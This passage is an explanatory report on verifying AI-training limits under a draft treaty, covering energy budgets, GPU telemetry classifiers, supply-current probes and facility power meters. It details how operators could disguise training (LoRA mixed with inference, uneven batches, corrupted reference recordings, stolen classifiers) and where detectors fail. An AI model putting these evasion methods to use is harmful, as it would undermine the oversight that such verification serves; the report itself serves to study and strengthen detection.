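Hidden work would also run faster at lower precision. On a Blackwell workstation card, 4-bit arithmetic has twice the peak rate of 8-bit, according to *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026). If 8-bit work is twice as fast as 16-bit, as on the A100, the capacity ratio would be 4. With the A100's other figures unchanged, the worst-case β would rise from 1.16 to 1.56.

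### From one chip to a data centre

All the measurements behind these values come from A100s, an older model, and most of them from a single card. The method should apply to other chips, but the values would have to be measured again. On the B200, for example, Liu and colleagues report 381 to 403 millijoules for multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices at 8-bit precision, or about 0.35 to 0.37 pJ per operation, even with the chip's overhead included and realistic data in place of zeros. The 2.53 pJ minimum for useful work may therefore be much too high for newer chips.

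Kimpson and colleagues also read the energy from the chip's own counter, for which NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure. This was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating, but a verifier would use an external meter. That meter would also measure losses in power conversion and cooling, which would widen the overhead range and raise β. The missing clock tests could also raise β, because a wider choice of voltages might let both the declared and the hidden work use less energy.

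They calculate β only from total energy and leave changes in power over time for future work. Those changes could provide more information, because a chip cannot change its speed and power arbitrarily.

There is no version of β for a whole facility. Each chip has its own spare time, and the operator can distribute declared work among chips and number formats as it likes. A rough calculation still shows what the single-chip values might mean for the draft treaty. Suppose that 1,000 A100s each hid the given share of their capacity without a break, and that every hidden operation counted towards a training run:

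| Hidden share of capacity | Time to 10²² operations (monitoring threshold) | Time to 10²⁴ operations (prohibition threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 8 hours | 32 days |
| 0.41 | 22 hours | 90 days |
| 0.34 | 26 hours | 109 days |
| 0.059 | 6 days | 629 days |

Even if all the additional conditions held, this site could complete a run above the monitoring threshold within a week without the energy reading revealing it. The reading would be more useful against prohibited runs, which would take more than 20 months here. But a site with 20,000 chips and the same hidden share could finish a prohibited run in about a month.

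## Recognising training from measurements at the chip

A chip's power rises and falls in patterns that vary with the kind of work, and β leaves these patterns out. Three studies published in 2026 use them to recognise training on individual chips.

### What training adds to inference

A language model consists of many layers, most of which multiply their input by a matrix of parameters, or weights. Inference runs text through these layers in a forward pass. Training also starts with a forward pass, but the chip then runs a backward pass to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. The optimiser then uses the gradients to update the parameters.

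The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of its input and one for the gradient of its weights. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as many operations as reading the same text with the finished model.

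Wang and colleagues recorded the power of NVIDIA chips ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. In fine-tuning, where an existing model learns from new examples, each forward pass briefly drew high power, and the backward pass that followed was longer and more variable. Power dropped whenever the chip saved a copy of the model. Inference alternated between prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once and briefly draws high power. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and draws less power.

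The optimiser update does little arithmetic on a large amount of data, so memory speed limits it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that this update was the clearest sign of training in the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200. The current was quieter during the update than during the forward and backward passes around it, and more of its variation was at low frequencies.

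Training also needs more memory than inference. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB in 16-bit format. Full training adds another 14 GB for the gradients and, with the widely used Adam optimiser, typically 56 GB for two running averages per parameter. But inference software stores intermediate results for each user's request and can fill a chip's memory too, so full memory is weak evidence of training.

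Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning, weakens all these marks because it freezes the original parameters and trains only a small set of additional ones. The frozen layers then need only one multiplication in the backward pass, and the optimiser has far less to update and store.

A rule based on the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic would not be enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari measured this balance for 286 configurations of inference and other forward-only work on an H100 NVL, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range for training. Prefill in 32-bit format was almost identical to training by this measure. They therefore relied on how several readings change over time.

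### Classifying telemetry from nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari took their nine NVML readings once a second during 1,404 runs, which used about 117 GPU-hours. The runs covered nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Of these runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and graphics.

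They divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as average power, how regularly the power pattern repeated, and how power and memory use changed together. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not.

The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs it had not learned from. It recognised 98.9% of the windows in which the chip was training a model and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. At that rate, a chip running permitted inference all day would produce about 88 false flags in 2,880 windows. A verifier could wait for repeated flags before acting, but this helps only if the errors are scattered, because a permitted program that regularly resembles training will keep producing false flags.

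The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. After learning from eight of the GPU models, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. Classifiers that learned from only one model were less reliable, and one that learned from a consumer card often did worse than chance on data centre chips. A verifier would therefore need examples from a range of chips, but perhaps not from every model it monitors.

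Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they devised new ways to disguise training, tested them on the current classifier, and retrained it with the results. This produced 20 families of disguise. Once trained on examples from a family, the classifier detected that family every time. A real operator might use a disguise that the verifier has never seen, so Rahman and Tajdari also trained the classifier with one family left out and tested it on that family.

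| Disguise left out of the examples | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Training across several GPUs (4 families) | 99.6–100% |
| Training on one GPU (14 families) | 59.1–100%, average 93.8% |
| Full training, designed with access to an earlier classifier | 87.4% |
| LoRA, designed with the same access | 42.6% |

The average across the 20 families was 92.2%, or 95.2% without the two designed with access to the classifier. Those two represent the case where an operator has stolen the verifier's software, so the verifier would have to keep the classifier secret and update it often.

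The weakest results matter less than they seem to, because one chip cannot train a large model in a reasonable time. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would take about 80 years to reach the draft treaty's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training across several GPUs is more relevant, and it was the easiest to detect because the chips must exchange gradients. However, even eight H100s would need about ten years to reach the threshold, and the study did not test larger clusters. Thousands of synchronised chips might be visible in a whole site's power draw, which *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines.

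Disguises that kept the main processor busy also raised power use outside the GPU. On a desktop computer connected to a smart plug, everything except the GPU used 180–230 watts under these disguises, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. NVML did not measure the difference, but a verifier with an outside meter could have noticed it.

All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard AI software library. A state could write its own low-level code, which might control a chip's behaviour more precisely. The tests did not include inference servers that handle many users at once, which are likely to be common in a monitored data centre. The results also depend on the telemetry being genuine.

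### Measuring the supply current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe that could belong to the verifier. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that senses changes in a cable's current through its magnetic field, around the auxiliary supply cable of a single H200 NVL and sampled it about 10 million times a second.

Their collection contains 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work. It covers 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of fine-tuning, and 25 activities unrelated to AI, including leaving the chip idle. One random forest separated AI from other work, and another separated training from inference. Together they labelled 97% of recordings correctly when tested on models excluded from their training data. Always choosing the most common class would have been correct 55% of the time.

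The high sampling rate was largely unnecessary. Accuracy was still 94.6% at about 38,000 samples a second, because almost all the variation from AI work was below 20,000 cycles a second. A simpler instrument might therefore be good enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp added 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. The detection ranges in the table are 95% intervals across the 17 models. They report the loss of speed relative to ordinary full fine-tuning for four of the models.

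| Disguise | Detected without disguised examples | Detected after learning the other three disguises | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Full training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

For the LoRA disguise, they added a check for the brief dip in current during an optimiser update, which raised detection to 98–100%. They set its threshold so that none of their recordings of undisguised inference or non-AI work triggered it. The check therefore could not add false alarms on those recordings, but the false-alarm rate on new permitted work could be higher.

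If the same speed losses applied to the hypothetical site with 1,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take between 41 and 95 days instead of 29. A government might accept that delay, though a company in a hurry might not. The losses are calculated as if all the added inference were wasted, so they would overstate the burden on an operator that had customers for it.

The study's design made detection easier because every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. In the example from Scher and Thiergart, an iteration of Meta's Llama training took 6.2 seconds, so a five-second recording could have missed the update entirely. Longer recordings would avoid this problem but delay the alarm.

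### Comparing a chip's work with its declaration

Classifiers that detect training workloads need examples of them, preferably including disguised ones. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead modelled only the permitted work and flagged anything that departed from it. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this kind of baseline check, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested it with off-chip signals.

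The experiment used a similar probe, sampling about 200,000 times a second, on one H200 NVL and collected 23.4 hours of recordings. All the AI work came from one model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The declared work consisted of prefill, decode and idling.

Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of this work. The method repeatedly splits the recordings at random values of their features. An unusual recording takes fewer splits to separate from the rest, so it gets a higher anomaly score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of the windows in a second set of declared recordings. During monitoring, the system scored the latest five-second window of current once a second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

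Kimpson tried five general ways to disguise training: alternating it with inference, running both at once, varying the timing, adding padding and lowering the power limit. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows under each kind of disguise. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Where an episode set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds, but 47 of the 188 began while an alarm was already active.

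The system raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip spent only 28 minutes of that time on decode and was idle for the rest, and the test day included no declared prefill. No alarms occurred during decode, but such a short test is statistically compatible with up to 6.3 alarms an hour. Even at one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 alarms a day. A verifier would need to combine alarms across chips or investigate only persistent ones.

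The margin between permitted and hidden work was also narrow. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run most like declared work scored 0.658. A larger site would produce more varied signals, especially if several chips shared a probe, which Kimpson did not test.

### Incomplete and corrupted recordings

The check depends on its reference: the recordings used to fit the model and those used to set the threshold. If inspectors forget to record a declared activity, its signal will look unfamiliar and set off an alarm when the chip later performs it. With only decode in the reference, the system was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This made it useless as a monitor, but the verifier could see that something was wrong and make a better recording.

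If the reference recordings are corrupted, the monitor can fail without any sign. An operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording may cause the check to learn that training is normal, or to set its alarm threshold too high to catch it. Permitted work raises no extra alarms, so the faulty monitor looks the same as a working one at an honest operator's site. In Kimpson's tests, a small amount of training in the recordings used to set the threshold was enough to hide one of the disguised runs.

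An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson included idling in the threshold recordings but not in those used to fit the model, the unfamiliar idle signal pushed the threshold up. The system then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared decode or idling.

The verifier can test for silent failure by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the one with the mistaken threshold flagged 0.17%. But ordinary training is comparatively easy to recognise, and one corrupted monitor still flagged it while missing disguised training. The test therefore needs examples of training that closely resemble the declared work, so a verifier that chose this method to avoid collecting such examples would still need some to test it.

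Inspectors would also have to control what runs on the chip during the recording and return on several days. A reference made from about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of the decode windows recorded on other days. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged only 0.6% of decode windows on the test day.

### Learning training or learning the declared work

Kimpson also built a classifier using Gargiulo and Kulp's design and trained it on the chip it would monitor. It too detected all 188 hidden episodes. It raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of decode, compared with none for the check against declared work, but that period is too short to show whether the difference is reliable.

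The methods differed more clearly on unfamiliar work. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and applied them to the new recordings. The classifier trained only on undisguised work flagged 2.4% of declared prefill, but entirely missed a run in which training and inference shared the chip. The one also trained on examples of disguised training caught that run, but labelled every window of declared prefill as training. A verifier could not have predicted either error from the original recordings. The measurements may account for some of the problem, because the two studies processed their signals differently and Kimpson's version did not fully reproduce the published accuracy.

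| | Classifier for training | Check against declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | Training, inference and other work, preferably with disguises | Every declared activity |
| Where to record them | Possibly on the verifier's own chips | On the operator's chips, under supervision |
| Meaning of an alarm | The work resembles training | The work does not resemble the declaration |
| Main weakness | New disguises and unfamiliar permitted work | Missing or corrupted recordings |

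The check against declared work would suit a data centre that serves a few approved models for months at a time. It would suit a cloud provider much less well, because customers constantly start new programs that could each require another recording. When Kimpson ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the check correctly signalled an alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier signalled none. Detecting such work might be unnecessary under an agreement that bans only large training runs.

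These results are relevant to Scher and Thiergart's 2024 judgement that a state's work would be difficult to classify from outside. They reasoned that the operator's chips, software and models might differ from those the verifier had learned from, and that a state could run any code to imitate permitted work. In their hypothetical example, training runs at 40% utilisation and inference at 20%. Slowing training to match inference would double its duration, which a determined state might accept.

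Evidence is mixed on whether classifiers work across different chips and software. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier transferred well between NVIDIA models, but Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers performed poorly on Kimpson's prefill, even though both studies used the same type of chip. The results on imitation are better than Scher and Thiergart expected. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested mostly failed, and they reduced speed by 28–69%, more than the earlier guess of 20%.

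But the researchers designed all these disguises themselves, and Kimpson did not adapt any to the detector or test the LoRA disguise that was hardest to detect elsewhere. A state could practise disguising training for years on its own chips with its own probes. Scher and Thiergart's doubts still seem justified for a classifier used alone. Their proposed baseline check looks more promising than it did in 2024, provided inspectors can trust the recordings.

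### What a training flag adds to a declaration

A declaration could include the number of chip-hours that a classifier labelled as training. Multiplying this number by the chip model's peak rate would give a rough upper limit on how much training took place.

Suppose the 1,000-H100 site runs for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the classifier labels 10% of that time as training. At the peak 16-bit rate, those 72,000 chip-hours could supply at most 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the classifier missed no training, the verifier could rule out a prohibited 16-bit training run of 10²⁴ FLOP during that month.

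The monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is much harder to enforce this way. If the site ran only inference, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would still label about 22,000 chip-hours as training. At the peak rate, chips could perform 7.8 × 10²² FLOP in that time, nearly eight times the threshold. The classifier would need far fewer false alarms, or the verifier would need other evidence, such as whether many chips were training at the same time.

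A flag also does not identify the model. A thousand small fine-tuning jobs could take as many chip-hours as one large run, and a treaty might allow all of them. A flag from the check against declared work is even less specific. The check flagged a run that performed all the calculations of training but discarded every update, so the model never changed. Kimpson compares such a flag to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation.

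Some of the computing that goes into a new model may also be inference. Scher and Thiergart warn that generating synthetic training data, which is inference, could come to take up most of the computing used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from their scores, so much of the work is inference too. None of the three studies tested reinforcement learning. A classifier could correctly label such work as inference even though it contributed to a prohibited model, and a check against declared work would probably accept it if the operator had declared inference with the same model.

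## Recognising training from a facility power meter

Chip-level detection needs a probe or a telemetry feed at each chip. Metering a building's power supply needs only one sensor, which the verifier can own. But it loses nearly all the detail, because it combines the power draw of thousands of chips, their servers and the cooling plant into a single number. One sign of large training runs, the iteration cadence, should still be detectable in the total.

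### Why a building's power rises and falls

The chips in a large training run compute and exchange results in step, so their changes in power add up. If 10,000 chips each drop by 200 watts at the same time during the exchange, the site's power falls by 2 MW. If they rose and fell independently, most of the changes would cancel, leaving a typical variation of about 20 kW. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between AI training sites and conventional data centres, where many unrelated tasks average out into fairly smooth demand.

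*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply that smooths these swings, reports that an H100's power draw can drop by 80% almost instantly. Meta reported swings on the order of tens of megawatts across a data centre while training its Llama 3.1 models. Training also leaves little spare power because its peaks are synchronised. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites measurements from cloud data centres in which training came within about 3% of the power limit, while inference stayed about 21% below it.

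These swings are slow enough to pass through ordinary electrical equipment. A chip can change its power within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* explains that server power supplies stretch each change to about 50 milliseconds at the facility level, which is still short compared with a cycle of about a second.

Grid measurements confirm that such cycles are visible outside the facility. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (2026), Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues at Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, traced swings of 10 to 15 MW, seen on a power line in July 2025, to one of the two supplies of a 100 MW data centre. The swings had looked like grid instability because a nearby line had just gone out of service, but the same cycling had been present before the outage.

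They then examined about a year of records. The data centre's power cycled 0.7 times a second (0.7 Hz) in the summer of 2024 and at 0.4 Hz almost a year later, but the most common rate was 0.2 Hz. Each pattern lasted at least several days. They did not establish what the chips were doing, so the records show that a meter can detect such cycles, but not that training caused them.

### A model of training power

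Companies rarely publish facility measurements, so researchers who study these swings mostly work with simulated data. Ko and Zhu built a model to test whether data centres could disturb the grid (*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, 2025). For each iteration, the model randomly draws the length and power of the computing and communication phases from ranges based on published measurements.

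| | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations per second | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Share of each iteration at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop in the low phase | 30% | 80% |

A training run with one iteration a second might draw 10 MW for 0.7 seconds and 7 MW for the next 0.3 seconds. The length of an iteration typically varies by about 10%. A whole data centre runs one dominant training job, which accounts for 90% of the AI workload's power, and several smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which share the rest.

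Ko and Zhu could compare their profiles with public power traces only by general appearance. Researchers from Amazon's cloud division and Meta told them that the behaviour matched their own experience, which is useful support but does not test the numbers. The 30% drop is far smaller than the 80% that *EasyRider* gives for a single H100.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), which is separate from the study that produced β, Kimpson and colleagues used this model to simulate what a verifier's meter would record. They added a gradual drift in the cadence because a run's speed can vary. Every chip must wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours.

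The model did not include inference, so a simulated inference load was written for it. The load's power averages half its peak and fluctuates randomly as requests arrive and finish, with brief pulses when the chips read new prompts. It is deliberately noisy, with more power than training at the frequencies of interest, but spread over many frequencies instead of concentrated at one. Nobody has checked the inference load against measured data. Power at a real site with many independent inference servers would probably be smoother, which might help the verifier but might also make small permitted training jobs in the background stand out more and look like a large one.

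### Following a line that moves

A steady rhythm appears as a sharp peak when software splits a power recording into its component frequencies. If the rhythm drifts during the recording, the peak spreads across nearby frequencies, and a test for a fixed frequency can miss it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used Viterbi tracking, which follows the peak as it moves. The method comes from passive sonar and has also been used to search for gravitational waves.

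The tracker cuts each five-minute recording into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of every frequency in each frame. This produces a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. The tracker searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, which covers 23 frequency steps of 0.0625 Hz. A steady cadence forms a straight line across the grid, and the line bends if the cadence drifts.

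Next, the tracker turns the spectrogram into a contrast map, which shows how far each frequency stands out from the others in the same frame:

contrast = ln (power at this frequency ÷ median power across the searched range)

A contrast of 2 means that a frequency has about 7.4 times the typical power. Dividing by each frame's median prevents a general rise in the site's power from looking like a line.

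The tracker then looks for the path through the map, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

The subtraction penalises sudden jumps, because a real cadence usually drifts slowly. Suppose a line has contrasts of 2.0, 1.5 and 2.2 in three frames and moves by one step after the first. A path that follows it scores (5.7 − 1) ÷ 3 = 1.57. A path that stays at the original frequency, where the contrasts are 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1, scores only 0.8. The line's contrast outweighs the penalty for one step, but random noise rarely has enough contrast to offset repeated jumps.

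A five-minute map has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The tracker works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path that ends at each frequency, which guarantees that it finds the highest score without checking every path.

Even pure noise has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold that the path's score must exceed to count as evidence of training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated recordings from sites that ran inference instead of the dominant training run, alongside the same small background jobs, and set the threshold so that 1% of these recordings exceeded it. The threshold was about 0.91, and their example inference recording scored 0.73.

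### Results when the operator does not hide

The tracker detected every simulated training run when the cadence was steady or drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest drift, 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of steady runs, but only 59% when the drift was 0.1 Hz and 23% when it was 0.4 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues also estimated an upper limit on performance, using a test that was given the typical frequency pattern of both kinds of work. That test caught every run, so in this simulation the tracker has little room for improvement against an operator who is not trying to hide training.

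The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. The 1% threshold was set so that two of 200 simulated inference recordings exceeded it, and with so few recordings the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%. Even a rate of exactly 1% would produce about three false alarms a day at each site, since a day contains 288 five-minute windows.

A larger uncertainty is whether real inference looks like simulated inference. In practice, a verifier would set the threshold from recordings of the site made while no large training run was under way. Hidden training in those recordings could defeat the detector, as with Kimpson's single-chip check.

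A small laboratory test was also inconclusive. On a single A100, the cadence changed the power by only a few watts out of about 370, or 0.4%, because a single chip never waits for others. The signal should be much stronger in a large cluster. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on several chips with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

### The minimum meter

The main results assume a meter that takes 20 readings a second without averaging them. Kimpson and colleagues then varied the meter and the electrical path in front of it to find the point at which detection fails.

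| Condition | Training windows detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly 100% |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |
| Electrical path removes half the signal near the cadence | Nearly 100% |
| Electrical path removes 90–100% of the signal at 1.0–1.2 Hz | 45–63% |

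The meter must therefore take at least two readings a second, average each over no more than half a second, and have no filter in front of it that removes most of the cadence. Some meters filter out fast variations before sampling to avoid misleading readings, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

Averaging over a full cycle destroys the signal because the mean is the same wherever the window starts. In the earlier example, any one-second window contains 0.7 seconds at 10 MW and 0.3 seconds at 7 MW, so the meter would record a constant 9.1 MW, however often it reported. Averaging only weakens the signal at some other cadences. A one-second average retains about 64% of the amplitude of a 0.5 Hz cycle and 21% of a 1.5 Hz cycle. Sampling too slowly causes a different error. With one reading a second, a 0.9 Hz cycle looks like a 0.1 Hz cycle, which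 is outside the search range.

Most installed meters, not just the utility meters that store 15-minute totals, lack the time resolution needed to recognise training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the rack power supplies at a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The supplies measure power every 0.1 seconds but report a one-second running average, which Meta's systems record only every few seconds.

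The phasor measurement units at some substations are fast enough. Chatterjee and colleagues report that they work well between 0.1 and 2 Hz, which covers the tracker's range. Dominion used data from such units in its investigation.

Slower grid data might reveal one training run spread over several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses readings taken once a second to check whether the power of different data centres rises and falls together. Its index is the share of the total variation that a single common pattern can explain. For three sites, the index is about 0.33 if they vary independently, 0.73 if the correlation between each pair is 0.6, and 1 if they move in step. On a simulated grid with three AI data centres, the method clearly separated coordinated periods, typically of 10 to 30 seconds,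 from normal ones.

How fast the meter must be also depends on how fast frontier models iterate. Scher and Thiergart use a 6.2-second iteration for a Llama run, which is 0.16 Hz, and the rhythm Dominion saw most often was 0.2 Hz. Both are well below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. The tracker might still detect these cycles, because a sharp rise and fall in power also produces peaks at multiples of the basic frequency. If it didn't, the verifier would have to search lower frequencies using longer frames, which would delay detection. The meter could then be slower, because a one-second average retains about 96% of the amplitude of a 0.16 Hz cycle.

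### What concealment costs

An operator who knows about the meter can try to disturb the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight classes of concealment at 46 settings, assuming that the operator also knew the detector and its threshold. The tracker detected at least 95% of training windows at 43 of those settings. For some of the classes, they also measured how much concealment slowed a training program on one A100. The table includes a stronger form of work variation that they tested separately.

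| Class of concealment | Most windows hidden | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses between iterations | 24% | Training takes 159% longer |
| Deliberate drift in the cadence | 3% | 356% longer at one setting |
| Extreme variation in work per iteration | 55%, or 73% in its strongest form | No slowdown, but 93–267% more computation to learn as much |
| Higher power in the low phase | None | Measured only together with irregular pauses |
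| Shifted iteration boundaries | None | Not measured |
| A different cadence within the search range | None | Not measured |
| Gentler rises and falls in power | None | Not measured |
| Other jobs on the same supply | None | Not measured |

Varying the work is the only class that defeats the tracker at a bearable price. The chips stay busy, so the operator loses no time, but the model learns less from the same amount of data. Training updates the model after each batch of examples, and large batches have diminishing returns. By a standard approximation, the progress from one update is proportional to

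batch size ÷ (batch size + noise scale)

where the noise scale measures how much individual examples disagree about the best change to the model. In the experiment, the noise scale was about 14 units and an ordinary batch was 8. A batch of 64 uses eight times as much data but makes only about 2.3 times as much progress. Uneven batches therefore waste some of the computation.

Kimpson and colleagues measured this loss by training a model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. The strongest form of concealment needed 93% more computation than honest training to reach the same result, or 81% more after they tuned the settings for each. The weaker form, which hid 55% of windows, needed 267% more. If the 93% figure also applied at the hypothetical site with 1,000 H100s, concealment would lengthen a 29-day training run to 56 days. Frontier models are thousands of times larger than the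 one tested, and concealment could add a smaller percentage to their computation, because uneven batches waste less computation when the noise scale is high relative to the batch size.

The detector also improved when it added up the evidence from all possible paths rather than scoring only the best one. Detection rose from 45% to 61% of windows against the weaker form and from 28% to 36% against the stronger one.

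The result for mixing jobs is less reassuring than it looks because, as the hidden run's share of the power fell, the simulation gave the freed share to other training and fine-tuning jobs, which have rhythms of their own. In a separate test, three more elaborate classifiers detected every run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. It remains unclear whether a run that used only a tenth of a large inference site would be detected.

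The simulation also conflicts with experience at Meta. Raising the power in the low phase hid nothing in the simulation, but Ardestani and colleagues report that filling the low phases with dummy computation at their 150 MW site completely removed the pulses due to training and reduced performance by less than 3%. They did this to protect the grid and their own equipment.

They did not test whether a sensitive detector could still find the cadence, which might be detectable against very low background noise even when it is too weak to see on a graph. The simulated site's background jobs may also explain part of the difference, since smoothing only the main run would leave their rhythms detectable. Until someone runs the tracker on measurements from a smoothed site, the simulated result is weak evidence that this kind of concealment fails.

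Grid rules may require honest operators to smooth their power draw, in which case a treaty could not treat smoothing as suspicious. Southern Company limits oscillations to 10 MW across the tracker's entire search range. At a gigawatt site, that is only 1% of the load, compared with the 30% drop in the model. Batteries can also flatten the load before it reaches the meter, but Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this.

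### Watching for a whole day

Training runs last much longer than five minutes, so a verifier can combine the evidence from many windows. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs for each form of work variation. They compared every window's score with those of 5,000 windows without a dominant training run, which gives a value *p*: roughly the share of those windows that scored at least as high. They then converted *p* into a measure of evidence:

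evidence = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

If only 1% of ordinary windows score as high, the evidence is 5. If half do, it is 0.71, which counts slightly against training. The verifier multiplies the evidence from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows with a *p* of 1% would be enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125. At an honest site, each window's evidence averages about 1, so the product has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. This guarantee holds only if the windows are independent, and a real site's false alarms might cluster.

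| Observation time | Weaker form caught | Strongest form caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | – |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, the test raised three false alarms. If the verifier restarted the test daily, one site would have a false alarm about every two to three years, compared with three a day.

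Longer monitoring would not help detect 25 of the 26 runs that were missed (13% of runs), because the evidence from them did not grow over time.

A day can also be too long to wait for an alarm at a large site. At 40% utilisation, the 65,400 H100s in the earlier 100 MW example would pass the draft treaty's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours. Even with 93% more computation, the operator could train an equivalent model in about 21 hours. The alarm might therefore provide evidence of a violation only after the run had finished, when inspectors could no longer stop it.

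### Loads mistaken for training

The tracker detects a rhythm, and other activities can have the same one. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers that used more features of the power recording than the tracker does. In the simulation, these separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then applied them to five loads that train no model:

- a program that performs every step of training but discards each update
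- a program that calculates gradients without updating the model
- a repetitive program unrelated to AI
- an oscillation in the power-control equipment
- inference requests that arrive at regular intervals

Every classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. This was nearly inevitable, because the simulation created most of these loads by slightly altering the training signal or giving another signal a similar rhythm. The test therefore does not show how often such loads occur at real sites. It does confirm that no analysis of power draw can distinguish two activities that draw power in the same way. A faster meter would not help with the discarded updates, because the chip performs exactly the same operations as in training.

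Some of these loads do exist. The A100's own power management produced an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied. This should matter less in a large site, where the oscillations from thousands of separate controllers would mostly cancel out. Inference that repeats at regular intervals is a more serious problem. Servers that only read prompts, or process large batches of requests overnight, may repeat the same steps in unison for hours.

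A verifier could keep a list of known rhythms for each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments, but the operator could then hide training by moving its cadence to a frequency on the list. The Dominion record suggests that the list would need to be revised often, since that data centre's rhythm changed several times in a year.

Asynchronous training presents the opposite problem because it has no common rhythm: groups of chips work at their own pace and do not all wait for one another. Kimpson and colleagues limit their claims to synchronous training. In their one test of a loosely synchronised run, the three classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of recordings. A fully asynchronous run might leave no line. The simulation also omits reinforcement learning.

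### The size of the run

The contrast map compares each frequency with others in the same recording, so the tracker's score does not measure the size of a run. A small run at a quiet site can score as high as a large one at a noisy site.

The height of the power swings gives only a rough indication of the number of chips. A swing of 14 MW could come from about 67,000 H100s whose power drops by 30%, as in Ko and Zhu's model, or from 25,000 whose power drops by 80%. A verifier would also need to know the chips' utilisation to convert either chip count into operations, and a site's energy use gives only a loose upper bound on its total computation.

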